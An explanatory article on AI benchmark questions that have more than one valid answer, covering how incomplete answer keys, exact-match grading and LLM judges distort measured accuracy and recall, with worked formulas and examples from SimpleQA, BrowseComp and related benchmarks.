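# Benchmark Questions with Several Correct Answers and the Limits of a Fixed Answer Key

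## Questions with more than one correct answer, and how benchmarks grade them

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare them. Many benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on anything from school arithmetic to software repair. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the scores also shape investment and engineering effort.

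Each entry in a benchmark is called an item. In a question-answering benchmark, an item pairs a question with an answer key, the stored answer or answers against which a grader checks each response. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, calls an item a "task" and recommends writing a reference solution for each one, meaning a known working output that passes every grader. A reference solution proves that the task can be solved, but not that it has only one solution.

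Many questions have more correct answers than their answer key lists. A valid answer is any answer that satisfies the question as written, whether or not the key lists it, and a question's valid set is all of its valid answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. If the key lists only Holloway, a model that answers "Scarlett Johansson" may get no credit. A false rejection is a valid answer marked wrong in this way. How often false rejections happen depends on both the key and the grading method.

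### Three ways to grade

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program checks whether the response and the key are the same string. In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the model reads a statement about an animal and must reply with a number of legs, so the program only has to compare two numbers. Multiple-choice questions work the same way once a program has found the chosen letter in the response. Exact match is fast and cheap, and it gives the same result every time.

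Exact match can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the key. Grading programs usually tidy both texts before comparing them. The grader in *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for whole lists of items, lowercases them, collapses spaces and trims punctuation. Even then, correct answers are often rejected. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people label 141 answers that two language models gave to short factual questions, and the annotators judged 115 correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115, an acceptance rate (the share of a model's valid answers that the grading marks right) of 58%. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. A looser rule, which gives credit when the key's text appears anywhere in the response, reduced the false rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

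Some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. It is usually given the question, the response and the key, and returns a verdict. According to *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam problems, supplying the key and asking only for "correct" or "incorrect" is standard in recent work. Its judge agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of 70,431 responses to problems with whole-number answers, which are easier to grade than most. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on a model's answers to legal questions. The raters accepted 72% of the answers, and the judge rejected about 15% of those, including some that were right but less specific than the key.

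A judge's instructions determine how far it may depart from the answer key. The grading prompt in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) allows equivalent algebra, another name for the same chemical compound and small differences in rounding. The prompt in *CompassVerifier* (2025) includes the instruction "only compare with the given standard answer". Instructions like these let a judge recognise the stored answer in a new form, but give it no grounds for accepting a different answer that is also correct.

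Feng and colleagues measured the effect on 26 answers that a dataset labeled incorrect but their annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the key scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The sample is small, but the gap is wide and consistent with judges marking down correct answers that the key omits.

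Many projects combine exact match with a judge. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first checks the answers to search questions by exact match, and the judge reviews only those that fail. *KnowledgeBerg* uses a similar sequence and requires the judge to answer "false" when in doubt, so doubtful cases count against the model.

A checker is a program, a set of tests or a model that judges whether an answer meets the requirements, without needing it to match a key. Programming tasks are the familiar example. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported fault in a real software project and then runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic, a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others, so two solutions with hardly a line in common can both pass. A key could not list every correct solution to such tasks because the space of possible programs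 has no bound, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) makes much the same point about turning a description into a diagram and about writing a text under several instructions at once.

A checker can still accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. On IFEval, a benchmark whose checker tests mainly formatting rules, Zhou and Shbita tried a dummy model that always printed "AAA". It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a working script fails if the task does not say where to save it and the tests check a different location.

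### Why a right answer can be missing from the key

Answer keys can be inadequate for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Three of the examples below come from a table in *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training a search model on questions with more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues call every question in the table "ambiguous", but narrower terms are more useful here.

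The mildest problem is a correct answer worded differently from the key. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a key that holds "Federal Bureau of Investigation" when the model writes "the FBI". The question still has only one correct answer, and a competent LLM judge can recognize it in either form. Synonyms cause a similar problem. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge about early reading, reports that some keys turned out to lack valid answers when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym.

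The other items on the list involve answers that differ from the key in more than form. An alternative answer is a valid answer that differs in meaning from those in the key. Some alternative answers arise because the question is ambiguous, meaning that it can be read in more than one way and the readings have different answers. The snake question is ambiguous because it does not name the film. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state.

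A question can also have one reading and several answers. Lee and colleagues give the example "How should I organize my desk?", which has many sensible answers that are compatible with one another. Multiple answers are harder to notice in factual questions. A table in Zhang and colleagues includes the question of who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". Rodney Crowell, the performer, released work under more than one label, so Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment are both correct, but the answer key lists only Warner. The phrase "the record label" wrongly presupposes that he had only one.

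An underdetermined question has one reading, but its clues or data fit more than one answer because its writer described a particular target too loosely. Zhang and colleagues list a question that asks who called the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy one of the greatest thinkers. The answer in the key is "George Sarton", who wrote about Avicenna. The description also fits Mulla Sadra, and the alternative answer is Oliver Leaman, who wrote about him. Leaman's fit is debatable, since in the table he calls Mulla Sadra "the most important thinker", which is not quite the question's wording, and deciding whether an answer outside the key is valid can be as hard as answering the question.

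Correct answers can also differ in their level of detail without conflicting. Another question in the table asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın, a consort of an Ottoman sultan, died. The key gives Constantinople, and the alternative answer is Çırağan Palace, which stood inside the city. Feng and colleagues' grading form counts a more specific answer as a match if it is consistent with the key, and puts a coarser one in a separate class for further checking. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, label a right answer at the wrong level of detail "partially" correct and leave it out of the score. The same reply could therefore earn full credit on one benchmark and be left out of the score on another.

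Sources sometimes disagree about a fact. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ElephantBench, a benchmark built from disagreements like this. At most one of the two dates is true, but the question is what date "was reported" for her, so both answers are valid.

Finally, the key may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two faulty keys in a high-school exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. A wrong key rejects the right answer and rewards a wrong one. An automated review in *Before They Can Solve* (2026) classified 727 of 1,682 multiple-choice software-engineering questions (43.2%) as lacking a uniquely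 correct keyed option. In one, options A and C were identical, but the key accepted A and rejected C.

These faults occur together in ordinary datasets. Feng and colleagues audited 52 questions behind 60 of their answers and judged four questions ambiguous and 11 keys partly wrong. Three correct answers had been graded against keys that covered only part of the question, such as a key that gave only a river's end point when the question also asked for its source.

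Omissions are also harder to catch than wrong entries when a reviewer reads through a key, because nothing on the page shows that an answer is missing. Chen and colleagues planted wrong entries and omissions in answer keys and had language models review them. The models detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions.

### Two meanings of "recall"

The word "recall" is also confusing because researchers use it for two different things. The first is factual recall, a model's ability to produce a fact from memory. Calderon and colleagues take the term from the study of human memory and distinguish it from storage. They treat a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They count the fact as known only if the model can also answer differently phrased questions about it. The strongest models they tested had stored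 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, also uses "recall" for facts produced from memory, and its accuracy score is the number of questions answered correctly.

The second meaning of "recall" comes from scoring lists. *KnowledgeBerg* measures key recall, the share of the answers in the key that the model gave. This doesn't measure memory, since a model that copied the list from a web page would score just as well. Coverage is the share of all valid answers that the model gave, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only if the key is complete. When *AmbigQA* (2020) describes "maximizing recall" as the main difficulty in building its dataset, it is referring to hired annotators searching Wikipedia for every distinct answer.

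"Recall" can mean the share of a key's answers that a response contains or how well a model remembers facts, and the two are easily confused for two reasons. When each key has one entry and the model gives one answer, the share of key entries matched is also the share of questions marked right, which is naturally described as what the model remembers. Some benchmarks also test memory by asking for lists, so both meanings apply to one score. In ElephantBench, for example, models answer without consulting documents, and Pan and colleagues record "complete recall" if a response contains every answer in the key and nothing incorrect, "partial recall" if it contains only some of them and no error, and "failed recall" otherwise. The best model reached complete recall on 52.4% of questions, but it gave at least one verified answer and no incorrect ones on 97.6%. The lower figure therefore doesn't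 mean that the model had forgotten nearly half the facts.

It is also unclear from an incomplete list alone why answers are missing. A model that names only Sterling Holloway may never have learned about the 2016 film, or it may have learned about both films and answered for only one. Tang and colleagues try to distinguish these cases with further questions. They ask the model several times to list every plausible answer, have it write a more precise question for each, and keep the answers that it reliably gives again. The "failed" label also applies to a response that gives both of Mother Teresa's reported birth dates and a third, incorrect one, even though the model recalled both listed dates.

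Researchers have proposed four ways of dealing with questions that have more valid answers than their key lists. Some write only questions with one valid answer and discard any that fail a uniqueness check. Others try to list every valid answer and score the model on the whole set. A third group would, where possible, replace matching against a key with a checker that tests each answer against the question's requirements. A fourth group holds that a key will always contain some errors, and that its maintainers should use models' answers to find and correct them after release.

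## How an incomplete answer key changes measured recall and correctness

The case for any of these approaches depends on how much an incomplete key distorts scores, and in which direction. An incomplete key can raise a model's score as well as lower it, and can rank the worse of two models first. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) traced grading failures largely to keys that omit plausible answers, and warned that these failures make real differences between models harder to see.

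### Scoring a list of answers

Suppose that a question asks for a list. Let V be its valid set, K the answers in the key and P the answers that a model gave. Writing |P∩K| for the number of answers that P and K have in common, four ratios describe the result:

- Correctness, |P∩V| / |P|, is the share of the model's answers that are valid.
- Precision against the key, |P∩K| / |P|, is the share of the model's answers that the key lists.
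- Key recall, |P∩K| / |K|, is the share of the key's answers that the model gave.
- Coverage, |P∩V| / |V|, is the share of all valid answers that the model gave.

Anyone who has the key can compute precision against the key and key recall. Correctness and coverage require knowing which answers are valid, including those the key omits.

Suppose a question has ten valid answers, but the key lists only four. Model A gives five valid answers, only one of which is in the key. Model B gives the four answers in the key and one wrong answer.

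| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Key recall | 1/4 = 25% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Coverage | 5/10 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision against the key | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Correctness | 5/5 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |

Model A gave more valid answers than Model B and no wrong ones, so its true recall and correctness are higher. The incomplete key reverses both rankings and puts Model B well ahead.

If every entry in the key is valid, precision against the key either equals correctness or understates it, because any answer that matches the key is also valid. The difference is the share of the model's answers that the grader wrongly rejected, which is four in five for Model A and zero for Model B.

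Key recall can err in both directions. Let s be the share of the valid set that the key lists (0.4 in the example) and u the share of the unlisted valid answers that the model gave. Then

coverage = s × key recall + (1 − s) × u

Model A gave four of the six unlisted answers, so its coverage is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 67% = 50%. Model B gave none of them, so its coverage is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0% = 40%. Key recall equals coverage if the model finds listed and unlisted answers at the same rate. It understates coverage if the model finds a higher share of the unlisted answers, and overstates it if the model finds a higher share of the listed ones.

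Much therefore depends on which answers are missing. If the key's writers had picked their four entries at random from the ten valid answers, Model A's key recall would average 50% and Model B's 40%, matching their coverage. Precision against the key would average 40% and 32%, which is far too low for both models but ranks them correctly. Over many questions, random omissions would do little harm to a comparison of the models on these two measures.

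Answer keys are not random samples of the valid answers. A writer who stops after a few answers has probably recorded the best-known ones, which are also the ones a model is most likely to produce. In that case, key recall overstates the model's coverage of all valid answers. The overstatement can be more extreme if the key was in the model's training data, because the model can then repeat the listed answers without knowing any others. The possible error grows as the key gets shorter. If a question has ten valid answers and the key lists one, a model that gives only that answer has key recall of 100% and coverage of 10%.

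Wrong entries in an answer key can inflate both key recall and precision. If one of four entries is false, a model that gives all four as answers has perfect key recall and precision against the key, although only 75% of its answers are correct.

Knowing how many valid answers exist, without knowing what they are, would limit the range of possible coverage. In the example, Model A matched the key once and gave four other answers, so its coverage lies between 10% and 50%. Model B's lies between 40% and 50%. Because the ranges overlap, the scores don't show which model covered more. Usually even the number of valid answers is unknown. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) makes this point about knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between people, places and things. It also sets a useful standard, that a good estimate of a model's performance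 should stay the same if someone deletes true facts from a complete graph. Key recall does not meet this standard, since deleting six of the ten answers from a complete key would cut Model A's key recall from 50% to 25% and raise Model B's from 40% to 100%.

### Ranked answers

Research on knowledge graphs also shows that random omissions from the answer key can be harmful under other scoring rules. These models rank all possible answers, and a common rule scores each answer in the key as one divided by its rank, not counting other listed answers ranked above it. First place earns 100%, second place 50% and fifth place 20%.

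Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, describe a test question about which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The answer key listed only swimming and sailing. The model ranked each of them fifth, for a score of 20%. The four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also part of the Games. After Yang and colleagues checked the model's first 30 predictions and added the missing sports to the key, the score rose to 82%.

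They also derived a formula for the average score. Let N be the number of true answers to a question, β the chance that any one of them is missing from the key, and ℓ the share of true answers that the model recognizes. If answers go missing at random, the expected score is roughly

(ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

With 20 true answers, half of them missing from the answer key, the formula gives about 28% for a perfect model and 22% for a model that recognizes only half of the true answers. The perfect model scores so low because it can't distinguish listed answers from unlisted ones. It ranks all 20 at the top in an arbitrary order, so a typical listed answer has several unlisted ones above it. The formula also implies that scores rise more and more slowly as models improve. When two models' scores are this close, chance can easily put the weaker one ahead, though how often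 rankings change on real benchmarks has to be measured.

### Scoring single answers

Most benchmarks ask for one answer per question and report the share of responses that the grader accepted. Let c be the model's true correctness, h the acceptance rate for its valid answers and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. A response can earn credit in two ways. Either it is valid and the grader accepts it, which happens with probability c × h, or it is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway, which happens with probability (1 − c) × f. No response can do both, so the two probabilities add up:

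measured accuracy = c·h + (1 − c)·f

If a model is right 90% of the time (c = 0.90) and the grader accepts 85% of valid answers (h = 0.85) and 2% of wrong ones (f = 0.02), the measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.767, or 76.7%. Rejected valid answers lower the score by 13.5 percentage points, and accepted wrong answers raise it by 0.2.

The losses can be larger in practice. In the sample that Feng and colleagues had people label, 81.6% of the answers were correct, but measured accuracy was 47.5% under exact match and 69.5% under the looser matching rule. Differences in wording probably caused most of the false rejections, but the formula applies regardless of the cause.

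Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for LLM judges and show that measured accuracy is too high when c is below f / (f + 1 − h) and too low when c is above it. In their example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overstates the accuracy of any model whose true correctness is below 75% and understates it for any model above that. For the grader with h = 0.85 and f = 0.02, the threshold is about 12%, so almost any useful model would score too low. Omissions from a key usually lead to underestimates because they mainly reduce h.

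### When the order of models survives

The formula can also be written as

measured accuracy = f + c(h − f)

Suppose a grader accepts valid answers at rate h and wrong answers at rate f. If both rates are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (h − f). With h = 0.85 and f = 0.02, a true lead of five points shrinks to 4.15. The better model stays ahead as long as h is greater than f. An incomplete key that affected all models equally would therefore make benchmarks less sensitive without changing the models' order.

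The ranking of two models can reverse if h differs between them. Suppose a second model is right only 85% of the time, but the grader accepts 90% of its valid answers. With f still at 0.02, it scores 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 76.8%. The first model is right five percentage points more often but scores 76.7%, because the grader's acceptance rate for its valid answers is five points lower.

Differences of this size are realistic. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three popular grading programs on models' answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% of a strong reasoning model's right answers on average, and 78% on one difficult dataset. Huang and colleagues call this acceptance rate "recall", a third use of the word. It was lower for stronger models than for weaker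 ones, which they attribute to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and that the programs then misjudge. They counted an answer as right only if it agreed with the key in substance, so the programs rejected right answers only because of their form. Alternative answers would cause further false rejections.

LLM judges can also make errors that favor one model over another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

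If h and f are known, solving the formula for c removes the error:

c = (measured accuracy − f) / (h − f)

For the 76.7% score, this gives 0.747 / 0.83 = 90%, as expected. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges, with h and f estimated from a sample of answers that people have labeled. In one of their cases, people must label about 200 answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points.

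When the key is incomplete, the people who label the sample have to research any answer it doesn't list to decide whether that answer is valid. If they only compare answers with the key, they will label valid answers that are missing from it as wrong, and the correction won't reduce the error.

The error-rate estimates also have to suit the model. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with the same pair of error rates, the comparison got worse, and Gemma 3 appeared to be 33.0 points behind under one judge and 21.8 under the other. The correction divides by (h − f), which is small when a judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so a small mismatch in the error rates then causes a large error in the result. Another method, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times its true lead.

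### A model that knows more than the key

An incomplete key can lower h even when the wording is ordinary and the judge is careful. For example, suppose a model can give four valid answers to a question and picks one at random, but the key lists only one of the four. The model is always right, so c = 1, but its answer matches the key only one time in four, so h = 0.25 and its measured accuracy is 25%. A model that can give only the listed answer scores 100%.

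When the key lists only one answer, learning more correct answers can lower a model's score. If a model knows two correct answers, one of them listed, and picks between them at random, its expected score is 50%. With ten known answers, it is 10%. Across a benchmark of such questions, a model that knows four answers to each would score 25%, the same as one that knows only the listed answer to a quarter of the questions and gets the rest wrong. Accepting a match on any of four tries would help only partly, since independent random picks would include the listed answer in 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of cases. Adding a second of the four answers to the key would double the single-try score to 50%.

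Real models also spread their answers like this, though less evenly. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache. Of 20 responses, 18 are correct, with twelve naming ibuprofen and six naming acetaminophen. Measured accuracy is 90% when the key includes both drugs, but it would be 60% with only ibuprofen and 30% with only acetaminophen.

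Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers agree. To study confidence, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Questions with more correct answers were easier. Llama 3.1 70B answered 48.0% of the one-answer questions correctly and 61.7% of the six-answer ones. But its confidence, measured by agreement, fell 15.4 points, from 51.3% to 35.9%, compared with 5.6 points for the much smaller 8B model in the same family. Wang and colleagues suspect that larger models know more of the valid answers and alternate among them.

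If they are right, a one-answer key would reject more correct answers from larger models than from smaller ones. The acceptance rate would then be lowest for the models with the best factual recall, which is the pattern most likely to reverse a ranking of models. MACE does not test this directly because its keys are meant to list every correct answer.

### An early formal framework

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, gave an early formal statement of the problem. They call a task indeterminate if some items have more than one correct response. This can happen because an item is ambiguous or vague, meaning that it is unclear where to draw a line. Their example asks whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may recognize an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers football team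 and answer "no". A Dutch reader may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer "yes".

Benchmark builders usually collect several people's answers to an item and combine them into one "gold label", which serves as the key. Guerdan and colleagues compare this label with the item's valid response set, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead question, the set is {yes, no}. The gold-label score is the probability that the model's response equals the label, and the true performance is the probability that the response is in the valid response set. In the terms used above, true performance is correctness measured against V instead of a one-entry K.

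The framework assumes that raters and models choose from a fixed list of options, so it does not cover open-ended questions, as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that someone can decide which interpretations are reasonable. A response that fits any one of them earns full credit, even if the model did not identify the others. The framework does allow for rater error, treating disagreement among raters as a mixture of mistakes and informative differences in interpretation.

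Guerdan and colleagues tested the framework on randomly generated data rather than real model output. The gold-label score was lower than the true performance, and the gap grew with the proportion of indeterminate items. This direction is expected because, if the gold label is itself a valid response, every match with it is a correct answer and the only possible errors are false rejections. The simulation therefore illustrates the definitions more than it provides evidence about existing benchmarks.

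The more practical contribution is a way to estimate a range for true performance without finding every valid response. There are two versions. The prevalence bound needs only an estimate of how many items are indeterminate, for example from inspecting a random sample, while the partition bound requires knowing which items they are.

In a simplified example, the gold label is always valid, a model matches it on 70 of 100 items, and 20 of the 100 items are indeterminate. Up to 20 of the 30 rejected responses could be valid, so the prevalence bound runs from 70% to 90%. If the evaluator also knows which 20 items are indeterminate and sees that the model missed the label on eight of them, only those eight responses can be false rejections, and the partition bound runs from 70% to 78%. The partition bound was also much narrower than the prevalence bound in Guerdan and colleagues' simulation.

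Indeterminate items are hard to identify. Guerdan and colleagues suggest measuring how much human raters, or the model's own responses, agree on each item, and treating items below some threshold as indeterminate. But people also disagree about questions that are merely difficult. A model's responses can likewise vary either because it has two right answers or because it has none and is guessing, as the headache example shows. Treating difficult items as indeterminate would make the range wider than necessary, and missing indeterminate items could leave the true figure outside it.

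One objection is that benchmarks should exclude ambiguous items. Guerdan and colleagues reply that removing every such item is generally not viable, because many safety evaluations concern judgments that many people regard as inherently subjective, such as what counts as harmful. This reply is persuasive for those tasks but less so for factual questions, where adding the year or the film to the question is often enough to leave a single answer.

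Their later work applies the same ideas to choosing an LLM judge. Evaluators normally make each human rater select one option, then pick the judge that agrees best with those ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that such forced choices lose information that no later analysis can restore. If 60 of 100 raters choose "yes" and 40 choose "no", the group may consist of two camps that each accept only one answer, or all 100 may find both answers reasonable and lean one way when forced to choose. Evaluators can keep this information by letting raters select every option they consider reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option that means both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item on a task with complete options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without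 them.

The 2024 framework lacked real data, but the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), adds it from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. These were rating tasks, not factual questions, so the figure may not apply to ordinary answer keys. Still, an evaluator who tests judges against single-answer labels may choose one that is poorly suited to questions with several valid answers.

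## The case for writing only questions with one answer

Most of the errors described so far occur only when a question has at least two valid answers. If a question has only one and the key lists it, wording is the only reason a grader might reject a valid answer. Supporters of single-answer questions therefore want benchmark builders to rewrite or discard every question that has a second answer before anyone runs a model.

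*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have only one answer. Grading is easy because an LLM judge only has to compare two short texts. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two. Scores on such questions are also repeatable. *AA-Omniscience* ran a sample of models ten times each and found that the standard deviation of every model's score was below 0.005, so it reports results from a single run.

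A fixed key also lets people compare models released months apart. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the accuracy of leading models on BrowseComp, OpenAI's web-search benchmark, rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months. If the key had changed during that time, or the judge had been free to accept new answers, nobody could tell how much of that rise came from better models.

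Disputes about the key matter more when a benchmark penalizes wrong answers. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, and a model that declines to answer neither gains nor loses points. Marking a correct answer wrong therefore turns +1 into −1, twice the loss it would cause under plain accuracy.

### Writing and checking the questions

SimpleQA relies mostly on wording to ensure that each question has one answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, Chicago and the law firm where they both worked, so the writer must ask "which city" or "which company". Writers must also replace "when" with "what year" or "what date". Answers have to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner names the season. Wei and colleagues did not let writers add "as of 2023", because they thought it would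 make the questions contrived.

ChatGPT classifiers screened the draft questions for faults such as having more than one answer, and writers revised the drafts they flagged. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer. A question remained only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites.

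As a final test, a third person answered 1,000 random questions. The judge marked 944 answers correct and 56 wrong. Wei and colleagues attributed 15 of the 56 to the judge, 13 to the person answering and 28 to the questions themselves, so they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. By this count, the judge accepted 944 of the 959 answers that agreed with the key, or 98%. Models' longer answers are probably harder to grade, but 98% is far above the 58% for exact match in Feng and colleagues' sample.

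Some of the faulty questions had several correct answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Under SimpleQA's grading rules, an answer that adds a wrong name to the correct one is incorrect, so a model that gives both years would probably be marked incorrect.

*AA-Omniscience* automates much of this work. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) writes questions from authoritative sources and revises them. Many cases could answer "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the agent changed the question to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about how much a copper mine would produce at a given copper price because it classed the question as too ambiguous.

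In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more problems in SimpleQA than the 3% estimate suggests. They first cut the set to 1,218 questions, mainly by removing near-duplicates and balancing topics, and then compared the sources behind each answer. They dropped 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one answer, and another 44 whose sources gave numbers too far apart, for a total of 12% of the 1,218. The 3% and 12% figures are not directly comparable, because sources can conflict even when a question is sound, and because Haas and colleagues had favored questions that leading models got wrong.

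That preference for hard questions may have raised the share of faulty ones. A question looks hard if models keep giving a valid answer that the key omits. Suppose 5% of draft questions have an unlisted second answer, and a difficulty filter keeps 80% of those questions but only 40% of the sound ones. The faulty share then rises from 5% to 9.5%. SimpleQA filtered for difficulty from the start, since writers could keep a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong.

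Haas and colleagues also replaced many numeric answers with ranges. For a question about "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the key now lists 2,111,578 but accepts any number between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. In effect, Haas and colleagues listed a valid set for each question they gave a range, which is easy when the set is an interval.

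### BrowseComp's inverted questions

SimpleQA's writers began with a question and narrowed it. BrowseComp's writers began with the answer. Its 1,266 questions test whether agents can find obscure information online, and *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote them:

1. The writer picks a known fact as the answer, such as the football match Ireland v Romania.
2. The writer lists things that are true of it but also of many others. The clues for this match include a five-year period, a Brazilian referee and the number of yellow cards.
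3. The writer combines clues until, as far as they can tell, only the target fits all of them.
4. The writer checks that up to five simple searches do not reveal the answer and that leading models fail. If another person finds it within ten minutes, the writer adds criteria to make the question harder.

Confirming an answer requires looking up one match report, but finding it may require going through hundreds of matches. The benchmark can therefore be very hard even though the key for each question is only a few words.

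The method does not guarantee a unique answer. *BrowseComp*, a blog post about the benchmark, says the creators aimed for "likely unique" answers by choosing clues with search spaces small enough to make a second answer improbable. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that writers were also encouraged to choose familiar topics and layer their criteria. Both measures rely on the writer's own knowledge of what else might fit.

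An invented example shows how one imprecise clue can give a question a second correct answer. A writer starts with *The Lamp Room*, a film shot on a tiny Scottish island, and adds clues one at a time.

| Clue added | Films that still fit |
|---|---|
| Released in the 1970s | 20,000 |
| The director had trained as an architect | 14 |
| The composer also wrote an opera | 3 |
| Shot on an island | 2 (the writer expects 1) |

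The last clue rules out a film shot in Arizona, but not one shot in Dublin, because Ireland is also an island. Both remaining films are valid answers, but the key lists only *The Lamp Room*. Changing the last clue to "shot on an island with fewer than 500 inhabitants" would fix the question. The writer is unlikely to notice the fault by rereading the question, because every clue is true of the intended answer. To find the second film, the writer would have to search from the clues, which the question is supposed to make difficult.

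Faults like this are common even among careful, expert writers. For *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), ten people with postgraduate degrees wrote inverted questions in Chinese, usually combining at least two kinds of clue. Several AI agents then answered the 404 questions that had passed a difficulty check, and annotators looked for answers outside the key that also met every constraint. They rejected 115 questions, or 28%, as ambiguous. The rate may have been different for BrowseComp's English questions.

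### Searching for a second answer

Newer benchmarks therefore include a separate uniqueness check. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses several models to generate a broad pool of candidate answers, and people then check whether any candidate besides the listed one satisfies every constraint. Generated question sets need such checks even more, because no writer who knows the subject has thought about each question.

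Zhao and colleagues generated the questions in LoHoSearch so that each was designed to have only one answer. They turned English Wikipedia into a graph of 7.6 million entities joined by the links between their pages. In one type of question, the program picks an obscure entity as the answer and three of its links as clues. The answer must be the only entity in the graph that fits all three clues, and more than one entity must fit if any clue is removed. In the film example, the first rule would have caught the Dublin film if the graph recorded where its crew had worked.

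A question with one answer in the graph can end up with several when a language model turns the links into English, because the model has to describe each clue vaguely so that a simple search won't find it. One published question refers to a pop singer and television host with one child, "born in the late 1970s". Zhao and colleagues therefore had several search agents of different ability answer each question, and dropped the question if any agent found another answer that fit.

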